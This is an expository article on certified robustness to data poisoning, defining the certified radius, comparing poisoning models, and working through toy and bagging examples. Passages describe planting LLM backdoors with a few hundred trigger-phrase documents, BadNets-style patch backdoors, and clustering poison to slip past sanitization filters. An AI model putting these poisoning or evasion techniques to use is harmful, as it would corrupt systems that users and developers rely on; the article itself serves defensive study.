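# The certified radius against data poisoning

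## Data poisoning and why a guarantee is wanted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. Here the system is a classifier, a program that assigns each input, such as an email or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers usually build a classifier by gathering a training set, D, of n labeled examples, from which a learning algorithm works out the rules for assigning classes. Anyone who can tamper with some of the examples can therefore influence what the classifier does later. The certified radius for a given input is the largest amount of tampering for which someone has proved that the prediction stays the same.

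Data poisoning is a practical worry because much training data comes from strangers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists several documented cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, and it went offline after less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. More recently, Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* on a campaign that asks website owners to hide faulty code in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect.

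NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in practice, since the attacker needs some control over training. But an attacker may need only a little control to poison a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned documents predicted success far better than their share of the data, which is a reason to measure an attack by the number of tampered examples,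 as most certified radii do.

### Training and prediction as one function

People usually think of a classifier as a function of its input, with the training set already fixed. Work on poisoning instead fixes the test input and varies the training set. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) treats training and prediction as a single function that takes a dataset and a test input and returns a label. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) writes this as f_x(D), the label that the test input x receives when the learner trains on the dataset D.

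This isolates the attacker's influence only if nothing else can change the label. Training a neural network normally involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can give x different labels. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) avoid this by sorting the examples before training and fixing the random seed, so that the same training set always gives the same label.

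Suppose a toy spam filter judges any message containing the word "invoice" by a majority vote of the training messages that contain it, and lets the message through on a tie. D has five such messages, four labeled "spam" and one labeled "legitimate", so f_x(D) is "spam". If an attacker flips one spam label, the vote is three to two and the prediction is still "spam". If the attacker flips two, the vote is two to three and the filter lets the message through. An attacker who can only delete examples needs three deletions, which leave a tie at one to one. An attacker who can only insert legitimate messages also needs three, for a tie at four to four.

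Counting votes is enough here because each example has a simple, known effect. No method this easy works for a neural network trained on 50,000 images. There are more than 10^40 ways to delete ten of those images, and checking each one directly would require retraining the network.

### The main kinds of attack

Inserting examples usually takes the least access. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) observe in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that it may require only a new user account, whereas modifying existing records means breaking into the system first. Deletion removes examples that would have supported the right answer. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes labels and leaves the inputs alone, as when spammers report honest mail as spam and mark their own as harmless. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the inputs, often too slightly for a person to notice,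 and the labels still look right.

Attackers also have different goals. Some try to reduce the classifier's overall performance, which monitoring its accuracy will usually reveal. Others want a particular input misclassified and are content for the classifier to work as before on everything else.

A backdoor attack alters both the training set and the test input. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST credits as the first of this kind, the researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that a guarantee about the training data still helps against such an attack, provided the patch alone is not enough to fool a classifier trained on clean data. Let x be the image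 with the patch already on it. If the clean classifier labels x correctly, and a proof shows that a certain amount of poison cannot change that label, then the backdoor fails up to that amount.

### Why passing tests is weak evidence

The obvious defence is data sanitization, which removes training examples that look unusual, for example because they lie far from the rest of their class, and trains on what is left. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) examined five such filters. They stopped all the existing attacks tried against them, which on its own would have given a defender good reason to feel safe.

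Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the filters. One filter discards any point that is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. An attacker can get past it by putting six poisoned points in the same place, since each then has five neighbours at distance zero, even if that place is far from the clean data. For filters that are harder to evade by clustering, they added the filter's rule to the attack as a constraint and searched for the most damaging points that would pass. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of IMDB film reviews rose from 12% to 29%. The attackers were assumed to know the clean training data and the test set, among other things. Such assumptions are common in security, where a defence that depends on secrecy is considered poor.

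Newer defences have similar problems. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that they often test at arbitrary and typically low poisoning rates. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, several defences worked when 0.5% to 5% of the data was poisoned but let far more attacks through at 20%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) notes that evaluation settings can also greatly change an attack's success rate, so a failed attack might have worked under slightly different conditions.

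An empirical defence rests on tests, so the evidence for it covers only the attacks that somebody ran. A certified defence comes with a proof, called a certificate, that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has invented. The guarantee applies only within that limit and only if any assumptions in the proof hold.

### A first certificate, for average loss

Steinhardt and colleagues took an early step in this direction by seeking an upper limit on the test loss that any attacker in their setting could cause. (Loss is a penalty for bad predictions, and it is never negative.) The attacker sees n clean examples and adds εn poisoned ones, where ε is a fraction such as 0.3. The defender discards everything outside a "feasible set" of normal-looking points, then picks the model with the lowest total loss on the remainder.

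Their argument replaces test loss with something easier to bound. They begin by substituting the loss on the clean training data, which is reasonable when the dataset is large and the model does not overfit. Adding the loss on the poisoned points can only increase the total. They also assume that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data, so that the defender in effect trains on all of it plus whatever poison got through. Since the defender chooses the model with the lowest total, that total cannot exceed what any other fixed model θ would have scored. And against a fixed θ the attacker can do no better than to place every poisoned point at the one feasible spot where θ does worst. For any θ, then, the damage is at most about

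(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ at any feasible point).

If a model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a worst feasible loss of 0.2, then with ε = 0.3 the limit is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, wherever the attacker puts the poison. An algorithm searches for the θ that minimizes this limit and produces a strong candidate attack in the process.

They applied this to support vector machines (SVMs), which here separate two classes with a flat boundary, on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (dogs and fish). In experiments with 30% poisoned data added, the SVM's error was at most 4% against all the attacks they considered. The certified upper limits on the error were higher, at 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. On film reviews, however, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter.

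All of these results assume that the defender knows the true centre of each class, which no real defender does. When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them and get more harmful points past the filter. The error on MNIST-1-7 then reached 40% at 30% poison, although the dataset remained safe at 5% or less. Computing the bound also requires clean data and a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer it as a tool for judging a defence during design, and say that it does not guarantee a deployed system's performance.

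### Why a bound on the average leaves each prediction open

Even if all those assumptions held, a person whose loan application is classified this way would learn very little from the bound. With an error of at most 7%, any particular application could still be among those misclassified.

A bound on a classifier's error under poisoning doesn't protect any individual prediction, because an attacker can choose the poison after choosing which input to target. Suppose a classifier labels 100 test inputs correctly, and there are 100 possible poisoned training sets, each of which changes the prediction on a different input. Every poisoned classifier is still 99% accurate, so an error bound of 1% holds, but the attacker can change any one of the 100 predictions by using the matching training set.

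Rosenfeld and colleagues considered an adversary who can tailor the tampering to each test input separately. They report that on Dogfish, such an attacker could push an undefended classifier's accuracy below 1% by flipping labels. They responded with a pointwise certificate, which guarantees that a single prediction would have been the same if an attacker had changed up to a certain number of training labels. Levine and Feizi extended such certificates to the insertion and deletion of whole examples, and likewise distinguish them from the accuracy guarantee of Steinhardt and colleagues.

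A pointwise certificate guarantees that a prediction stays constant, not that it is correct. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, says of a certified prediction that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". For a loan or parole decision, people may want the assurance that nobody forced the outcome by tampering with the data.

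The possible attacks are too many to list, so most methods prove a guarantee by changing the learner to limit each example's influence. They train many models, called base classifiers, each on part of the data, and combine their votes into a classifier called the ensemble. If an altered example can affect only a few votes, then overturning a large lead takes many altered examples, much as in the toy spam filter. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead presents a general framework for certifying standard, unmodified training.

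### The other certified radius

In most of the machine-learning literature, "certified radius" describes robustness to changes in the test input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied attackers who make small changes to the test image but leave the training data alone. Their radius is the straight-line distance from the image x, calculated over all its pixel values, within which the prediction provably stays the same. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

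The method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of x and takes the most common answer. The radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of copies that get the winning class, p_B is the share that get the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5 and shares of 84% and 16%, Φ⁻¹ gives about 1 and −1, so the radius is about 0.5. This radius covers changes to x with the classifier fixed, whereas the training-time radius covers changes to the training data D with x fixed and is typically a number of examples.

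The two are easy to confuse when an attacker poisons training data to shrink the test-time radius. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) did this in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* They made imperceptible changes to the training images of a single class, left the labels alone, and chose the changes to reduce that class's average test-time radius. For pictures of ships in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the average fell from 0.52 to 0.06 with one common training method. Across fifteen combinations of dataset, training method and noise level, the reduction ranged from a quarter to almost nine tenths. Older poison designed for ordinary training had barely affected the same training methods, so they, like other defences before them, had seemed robust until someone attacked them directly.

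The test-time certificates were true despite the attack. Each one describes the trained classifier, and Mehra and colleagues had moved that classifier's decision boundary closer to the ships. A training-time certificate for a given ship would have concerned whether its label could have been different without the poison. It would not have protected the ship's test-time radius, because the boundary can move closer to an image without crossing it.

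## What the certified radius is

Chen and colleagues define the certified radius of a classifier at a test input x as the largest ρ that satisfies

f_x(D′) = f_x(D) for every D′ in P_ρ(D).

As before, f_x(D) is the label that the learner gives x after training on D. The attacker's budget is ρ, usually a number of training examples. The poisoning model P_ρ defines what an attacker with that budget can do, and P_ρ(D) is the set of all training sets that the attacker could make from D. The equation is the invariance condition, which holds if the learner gives x the same label after training on every training set in P_ρ(D) as it does after training on D.

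### A case with nine examples

The definition is easy to check by hand for a learner that ignores x and predicts the most common label in its training set, with ties going to A. If D contains nine examples, six labeled A and three labeled B, the learner predicts A.

An attacker who wants B will flip As to Bs, insert Bs or delete As. The table gives the number of As and Bs after the attacker's best moves, with the resulting prediction in brackets.

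| Tampering | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 5–4 (A) | 4–5 (B) | 3–6 (B) | 2–7 (B) | 1 |
| Insertions | 6–4 (A) | 6–5 (A) | 6–6 (A) | 6–7 (B) | 3 |
| Deletions | 5–3 (A) | 4–3 (A) | 3–3 (A) | 2–3 (B) | 3 |

A flip moves a vote from A to B and narrows A's lead by two, while an insertion or a deletion narrows it by one, so the radius is 1 for flips and 3 for the others. The learner, the data and the input are the same in every row, so a radius means very little unless its poisoning model is stated.

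### The parts of the definition

Each test input has its own certified radius. In the nine-example case every input has the same radius because the learner ignores its input, but real classifiers use their input, so the radius can differ from one input to another. A spam filter may base its verdict on one email on hundreds of training messages and its verdict on another on only a handful. The toy filter in the previous section used five messages, which gave it a radius of 1 for flips and 2 for insertions or deletions.

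The radius is also specific to one training set, D, which most papers take to be the data before any attack. If D had seven As and two Bs, the radius for flips would be 2 instead of 1. Nearby training sets have similar radii, though. If a prediction has a flip radius of 5 and somebody flips one label, any training set within four flips of the new one is within five flips of the original, so the prediction still has a radius of at least 4.

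The radius is a worst-case measure because the condition must hold for every training set the attacker can reach. With a budget of two flips, the attacker in the nine-example case can reach 46 training sets: D itself, nine with one flip and 36 with two. Only the 15 in which both flipped labels were As change the prediction. Two accidental mislabelings would probably leave the prediction unchanged, but an attacker can choose one of the 15, so the condition fails at ρ = 2.

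### Why the budget is an upper limit

In every poisoning model that Chen and colleagues consider, the attacker can tamper with *at most* ρ examples, so an attacker who may flip three labels may also flip two, or none. The sets of datasets the attacker can produce are therefore nested. P_0(D) contains only D and lies inside P_1(D), which lies inside P_2(D), and so on.

The definition can refer to the "largest" budget because the sets are nested. If some training set in P_4(D) changes the prediction, it is also in P_5(D), P_6(D) and every later set, so the condition also fails at every larger budget. The budgets at which it holds therefore run from 0 up to some number without a gap, and that number is the radius.

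Suppose the attacker had to delete *exactly* ρ examples instead. In the nine-example case, the condition would fail at ρ = 4, since deleting four As leaves two As against three Bs. It would keep failing through ρ = 8, where the attacker can leave a single B. But at ρ = 9 the training set would be empty, and the learner predicts A on a tie, so the condition would hold again. The largest ρ that satisfies it would be 9, although four deletions are enough to change the prediction.

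Nesting also implies that the size of the smallest successful attack is the true radius plus one. Some papers use that number instead of the radius. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as the minimum number of label changes an attacker needs to succeed, and notes that the "maximum" version others use is one less. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) guarantees a prediction when the number of insertions and deletions is strictly *less* than its certificate. For the nine examples, where the radius is 3, a perfect certificate of this kind would be 4.

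Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define robustness as the smallest budget that lets an attacker succeed. They say a certificate of b means that the prediction will not change under an attack with budget b, but their formula only requires the robustness to be at least b. With six As and three Bs, the robustness to flips is 2, so the formula permits a certificate of 2 even though two flips change the prediction. Anyone comparing figures from different papers needs to check which convention each one follows.

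The "plus one" applies only when the budget is a whole number. If the attacker has several budgets at once, there may be no single largest one. In Rose and Oprea (2026), *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, the attacker has four limits, on the number of training examples altered, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. Altering ten images slightly is neither a larger nor a smaller attack than altering two heavily, so Rose and Oprea look for the whole region of combinations at which the prediction holds. They treat the usual radius as a measurement along one axis of that region.

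### The true radius and the certified radius

The literature uses "certified radius" for two different quantities. In the definition above, it is a property of the learner and the data, whether or not anyone can compute it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the same way. In that paper, a certificate is a lower bound on the certified radius, and it is exact if it equals the radius.

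By contrast, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, use "certified radius" for the largest radius at which they *can prove* that the prediction stays the same. Most reported numbers are of this kind, though the names vary. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, call theirs the "certified poisoning size", and Levine and Feizi call theirs a guaranteed lower bound. Even Chen and colleagues use the term in both senses. They call their algorithm's output the certified radius, but compute it from a condition that is sufficient for the prediction to stay the same and may not be necessary.

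The *true radius* is the largest budget at which the invariance condition holds, and the *certified radius* is the largest budget at which a given method proves that it holds. A certificate is sound if the radius it certifies never exceeds the true radius.

Suppose an analyst of the nine-example learner proves only that tampering with one example, in any way, can narrow A's lead by at most two. A leads by three, so after one insertion the lead is at least one and the prediction is safe. After two insertions, the proof guarantees only that the lead is at least minus one, which does not rule out a changed prediction. The certified radius for insertions is therefore 1, while the true radius is 3, so the certificate is sound but not exact. For flips, the same proof also gives a certified radius of 1, which is exact.

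A better proof would raise the certified radius for insertions from 1 to 3 without any change to the learner. The true radius changes only if the learner, the training set, the input or the poisoning model changes. So when a new method gives a larger certified radius than an old one, the classifier may be harder to poison, or the proof may only be tighter.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the true radius, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If changing k examples flips the prediction, the true radius is at most k − 1. Some tools for explaining or contesting a model's decisions search for such changes. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for the smallest set of training labels to change in binary classifiers with a convex loss, and found that relabeling fewer than 2% of the training points could always flip a prediction.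 With 10,000 training examples, that would put every prediction's radius against label changes below 200. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) looks for the smallest set of points to delete. Its search is approximate and sometimes finds no set, which proves nothing about the radius because the search may have missed one.

Computing the true radius is hard even for simple models. Trying all single changes, then all pairs, then all triples takes exponentially more work as the number of changes grows. Gupta and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, deciding whether their version of robustness is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast in every case almost certainly doesn't exist. Their version assumes that the attacker does not know the training procedure, and counts an attack as successful if *some* linear classifier fits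 all the altered labels and gives the test input the label the attacker wants. They compute lower and upper bounds instead. The radius can be very small. In one case, changing the labels of two training images out of thousands was enough for a linear classifier to label a handwritten 0 as a 4.

### A stable prediction can be wrong or worthless

The definition does not use the true label of x. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) call the property "prediction stability" and separate it from the ordinary risk of error. If the correct label for x in the nine-example case is B, the prediction A is wrong, but its radius for flips is still 1, so an attacker would need two flips to correct it.

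Gao and colleagues first define robustness using the true label, so a prediction that is already wrong has a robustness of 0, because no poison is needed to make it wrong. For certificates, they use the predicted label instead, because a learner usually can't tell for certain which of its predictions are correct and so couldn't restrict its guarantees to those.

The extreme case is a learner that ignores its training data. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one that labels every input negative. This learner is correct on every negative input but useless as a classifier. No poisoning can change its predictions, so the condition holds at every budget and there is no largest budget. Gao and colleagues set the robustness to infinity in such cases.

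A useful learner can also have an unlimited radius. If all nine training examples were labeled A, the majority learner would have an unlimited radius against deletions, because deleting As can never put B ahead. Its radius would be 4 against flips and 9 against insertions.

A certificate of 0 is always sound. Hanneke and colleagues note that any learner can offer it, because it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same if nobody changes the training data. A sound method can therefore be useless. A learner with a large radius can also be too inaccurate to be useful, so both the radius and the accuracy have to be good.

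Balcan and colleagues certify correctness instead of stability, which requires an assumption about the world. Suppose the nine examples now lie on a line at positions 1 to 9, with the three Bs at 1 to 3 and the six As at 4 to 9. The assumption here is that the true rule is a cut-off, with B below it and A above it, and that it fits all the untampered data. Any cut-off that labels a test input at 8.5 as B must lie above 8.5, so it mislabels at least the five As at 4 to 8. If an attacker has replaced no more than four examples, the true cut-off disagrees with no more than four, so it must lie below 8.5 and the correct answer is A.

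This guarantee is much stronger than invariance, but it fails if the true rule is not a cut-off. In general, the guarantee holds only if the true rule belongs to a class specified in advance, and it covers only inputs on which all the rules with few errors agree. A stability certificate doesn't require this assumption, which is one reason most work on real image data uses stability.

### Ties and abstentions

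The result for the nine examples depends on the rule for ties. If ties went to B, three insertions or three deletions would succeed, and the radius for each would fall from 3 to 2. The radius for flips would still be 1, because nine votes can't split evenly. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the smaller index and correct for this in their formula. Jia and colleagues require the winning label to stay strictly ahead, so a tie counts as a success for the attacker.

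A classifier may also decline to answer. The voting classifier that Gao and colleagues analyze returns a special symbol when no label has a strict majority. This symbol counts as an output, so an attacker who changes "A" to "no answer" has broken the invariance condition. On the nine examples, the radius for insertions is again 2. A user who considers a refusal harmless might prefer a looser condition that allows A or a refusal but never B, which would give a radius of 3.

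The certification algorithms of Chen et al. and Jia et al. can abstain for a different reason. They train many models, estimate how often the models predict each label, and return ABSTAIN when the estimates can't separate the top two labels. This is worse than a certified radius of 0, which at least establishes which label the classifier gives when trained on D.

### Learners that use chance

Chen and colleagues allow f_x to be "any deterministic or random function", but the invariance condition compares two labels, and a random learner has no single label. For example, a learner that picks one of the nine training examples at random and predicts its label will predict A two thirds of the time. Two runs on the same untouched D may give different labels, so taken literally the condition fails even at ρ = 0.

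One remedy is to fix the random seed. The learner might then always pick the fourth example on the list. Its prediction is now a deterministic function of the data, but an attacker who knows the seed can change the prediction by flipping that one label, so the radius for label flips is 0. The same is true whichever example the seed selects.

The other remedy is to define the prediction by an average. Jia and colleagues take the label that the random procedure is most likely to give, and Rose and Oprea similarly average over the learner's internal randomness. Here the most likely label is the most common label in D, so the averaged learner is the majority learner, which has a flip radius of 1. In practice nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Jia and colleagues estimate them from a sample of trained models. By default, the chance that any of their certified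 radii for the whole test set is wrong is at most 0.1%.

Even with a fixed seed, a learner's answer may depend on the order of the data. For example, a learner that uses the fourth example on the list may change its answer if somebody shuffles the list. Gao and colleagues don't count reordering against the attacker's budget, so such a learner could fail even if the attacker changes no examples. This is why Levine and Feizi sort the examples as well as fixing the seed. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* instead assumes that each poisoned example takes the same place in the training order as the one it replaces, and its guarantee applies to one specific seed. An engineer who retrains with a new seed has a different function f_x and needs a new certificate.

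Gao and colleagues also consider a weaker attacker, who has to poison the data before the learner draws its random numbers. A single flip against the learner that picks one example at random would then succeed only if the learner picked the flipped example, which has a probability of one in nine. This protection works only if the random numbers stay secret, and it makes a change of label unlikely but not impossible.

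### Summaries over a test set

Each test input has its own certified radius, and papers usually report two summaries of these radii. The more informative is certified accuracy at ρ, the share of test inputs that both are labeled correctly and have a certified radius of at least ρ. Abstentions don't count toward this share, nor do wrong predictions, even those with large certified radii.

Suppose we test a classifier on ten inputs. It labels seven correctly, with certified radii of 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. It gets two wrong, with radii of 2 and 9, and abstains on the last.

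| Budget ρ | 0 | 1 | 2–3 | 4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The figure for ρ = 3 means that the classifier will label at least 40% of these inputs correctly, whatever an attacker does with three examples. The real accuracy under attack may be much higher because, as Levine and Feizi point out, the measure lets the attacker choose the three examples anew for each test input, and poison that flips one prediction may not change the others.

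Median certified robustness reduces the curve to one number, but it has two definitions. Levine and Feizi use the largest attack size at which at least half of the *entire* test set is certified and correct. In the example that is 1, since certified accuracy is 60% at ρ = 1 and 40% at ρ = 2. Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median over only the *correctly classified* inputs. Four of the seven correct predictions have a radius of at least 3, so their definition gives 3 for the same classifier and certificates.

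Whether the median is taken over all test images or only the correct predictions matters most for inaccurate classifiers. One of Levine and Feizi's ensembles, with 1,000 models trained on CIFAR-10, had an accuracy of 44.52% without any attack. Fewer than half of the test images could be certified as correct at any budget, so the results table lists its median as "N/A". A median over only the correct predictions would still have existed.

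A median taken only over correct predictions can make a less accurate classifier look more robust. If the classifier in the example also mislabeled the three inputs with radii of 0, 1 and 1, its accuracy would drop from 70% to 40%. The remaining correct predictions would have radii of 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the median would rise from 3 to 6.

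## Which poisoned datasets count

The nine-example learner had a radius of 1 for label flips and 3 for insertions. On a large dataset, changing the poisoning model can change the radius by more than a thousand examples. Papers may also count the same tampering in different units.

### Six poisoning models

Chen and colleagues build their poisoning models from three operations: inserting an example, deleting one, and modifying one. A modification may change the input, the label or both. The attacker can use one type of operation or a combination, on at most ρ examples in total. The table applies each model to the nine-example learner, which predicts the majority label among six As and three Bs, with ties going to A.

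| The attacker may | Size of the poisoned dataset | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| insert | n to n + ρ | 3 |
| delete | n − ρ to n | 3 |
| modify | n | 1 |
| insert or modify | n to n + ρ | 1 |
| delete or modify | n − ρ to n | 1 |
| insert, delete or modify | n − ρ to n + ρ | 1 |

Modification includes label flips, so every model that allows it gives a radius of 1, whatever else it allows.

Chen and colleagues leave the model that allows insertion and deletion but not modification off the list, because deleting k examples and inserting k new ones has the same effect as modifying k. But if each insertion and each deletion uses one unit of the budget, replacing an example uses two, and the nine-example learner has a radius of 3. Levine and Feizi use this kind of budget.

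### Two distances between datasets

Jia and colleagues define the distance between a clean dataset D and a poisoned dataset D′ as

max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|,

where |D| is the number of examples in D, and D ∩ D′ contains the examples that appear in both. Levine and Feizi and Rezaei and colleagues use the symmetric difference, the number of examples that appear in only one of the two datasets:

|D \ D′| + |D′ \ D|.

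Suppose an attacker removes two of the nine examples in D and adds three new ones. D′ then has ten examples, seven of them from D. Jia and colleagues' formula gives a distance of 10 − 7 = 3, which amounts to two modifications and one insertion. The symmetric difference is 2 + 3 = 5. In general, if the attacker removes a examples and adds b, the first formula gives the larger of a and b, and the symmetric difference is a + b. The two are equal if the attacker only inserts or only deletes examples, but a modification counts as 1 in the first formula and 2 in the symmetric difference.

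A radius of 9 in the symmetric difference therefore covers nine insertions but only four modifications. Levine and Feizi's best median on CIFAR-10 against general attacks was 9. They note that their median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are larger than those of Jia and colleagues. That comparison works for inserted or deleted images, but for modified images it requires halving Levine and Feizi's numbers first.

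### One prediction with three radii

Jia and colleagues certify an ensemble method called bagging. Each base classifier trains on k examples drawn at random from the n training examples, with replacement, and the classifiers then vote. Let g be the gap between the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. A later section derives the formulas for the radius; ignoring some tiny rounding terms, it is the largest whole number below

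- n × (1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/k)) for modifications,
- n × (1 − (1 − g)^(1/k)) for deletions,
- n × ((1 + g)^(1/k) − 1) for insertions.

The MNIST training set has n = 60,000 examples. With k = 100 and g = 0.9 (for example, 95% of the votes for the winner and 5% for the runner-up), the expressions come to 357.6, 1,365.8 and 386.4. The same prediction therefore has a certified radius of 357 for modifications, 1,365 for deletions and 386 for insertions.

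An attacker can affect many votes by modifying a few examples because each classifier draws 100 training examples. If the attacker modifies 357 examples, or 0.6% of the data, just under 45% of the subsamples will contain at least one of them. The proof makes no assumptions about the learner, so it has to cover the case where a single modified example lets the attacker dictate a classifier's vote and every affected classifier would otherwise have voted for the winner. If 45% of the votes switched to the runner-up, the winner would drop from 95% to 50% and the runner-up would rise from 5% to 50%.

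An attacker who only deletes examples can't control any votes, because every subsample drawn from the remaining data consists of clean examples and could also have been drawn from the original data. At worst, deletion eliminates subsamples that favored the winner. To bring the winner's 95 points down to the runner-up's 5, the attacker would have to eliminate 90% of all subsamples, which takes 1,366 deletions.

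Inserting examples lets the attacker control the votes of subsamples that contain them, but it leaves the clean examples in place. The subsamples without an inserted example still split 95 to 5, so the attacker needs to control about 47% of all subsamples to force a tie, slightly more than with modifications. If the attacker can mix all three operations, the radius in this example is again 357, because modification does the most damage per unit of budget.

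In the nine-example case, deletion was as effective as insertion because each example had exactly one vote. They differ in bagging because the attacker controls every classifier that sees a planted example. For deletion attacks, Chen and colleagues mistakenly print 1 as the probability that a subsample of the poisoned dataset contains a tampered example, although their own definitions make it 0. With a value of 1, hardly any prediction could be certified.

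These radii assume that D is the clean data. A defender who computes the votes after a possible attack needs the radius for the opposite operation, because undoing an insertion requires a deletion and vice versa. Suppose classifiers trained on 60,000 examples vote 95 to 5, and an attacker inserted at most 1,365 of those examples. The deletion radius then guarantees that the clean data would have given the same label. If the attacker may have deleted examples instead, the defender needs the insertion radius, which is 386.

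### When part of the data is clean

A defender may know that part of the training set is safe, perhaps because staff collected it themselves. This knowledge shrinks the set P_ρ(D). The true radius then grows or stays the same, because a prediction that is the same for every dataset in the original set is also the same for every dataset in a subset of it.

Suppose someone has verified four of the six As in the nine-example case, so an attacker can't have altered them. The flip radius is still 1, because flipping the other two As gives B a majority. With five verified As, the attacker can flip only one, which leaves A ahead five to four, so the flip radius is unlimited. The insertion radius is 3 in both cases, because verifying existing examples doesn't stop an attacker from adding new ones.

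Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases: the training data has no clean part, a clean part made up of individual examples, or a clean part made up of whole classes. When the clean part consists of individual examples, they add it to the training data of every base classifier and draw the random subsamples only from the rest. In their experiments, certified accuracy rose at every budget as the number of clean examples grew, especially when the subsamples were small.

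This changes the learner as well as the poisoning model, so the rule that a smaller set of poisoned datasets can't reduce the radius no longer applies. Some of the improvement probably came from better-trained base classifiers. If half of the 60,000 examples are clean and each classifier still draws 100 from the other 30,000, each suspect example reaches about twice as many classifiers. For the same vote gap of 0.9, the modification radius then falls from 357 to 178. Drawing 50 examples instead of 100 brings it back to 356, provided the vote gap stays the same.

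When whole classes are clean, the defender can protect some decisions from the attacker. Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST, with only the nines open to tampering. They trained an ensemble to decide whether a digit was a nine, and a separate classifier to tell the other digits apart. The separate classifier used only clean data, so no poison could affect it, and it was up to 99.1% accurate. Certified accuracy was higher than with ordinary bagging at every budget.

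### Limits on each altered example

Under the six models above, an attacker who modifies a photograph of a cat can turn it into any image. An attacker who wants to avoid notice might make only small changes, which a poisoning model can reflect by limiting the size of the change to each example.

One way is to limit the total distance the training images move. RAB, a 2020 defence by Weber and colleagues, measures this total as a single straight-line distance across all pixels of all training images. Moving m images by ε each gives a total of ε√m, so a limit of 2 allows four images to move by 1 each, or 400 images by 0.1 each. According to Levine and Feizi, 2 was the largest certified radius reported for RAB on MNIST's ones and sevens, a training set of 13,007 images.

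BagFlip, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead counts how many features of an example, such as pixels, change and ignores the size of each change. Such a certificate may not cover an attack that moves an example only a small straight-line distance. If an attacker changes each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.01, the straight-line distance is only 0.28, but all 784 pixels count as changed.

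Rose and Oprea limit the number of altered examples and how far each one moves. On MNIST, their certified radius was substantially larger with a distance limit of 1 than with no limit, but most of that advantage disappeared at a limit of 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 2 is equivalent to turning four black pixels white. Their method masks small movements with random noise. Larger movements need more noise, which eventually makes the digits impossible to classify, so the loss of advantage at a limit of 2 may be due more to the method than to the true radius.

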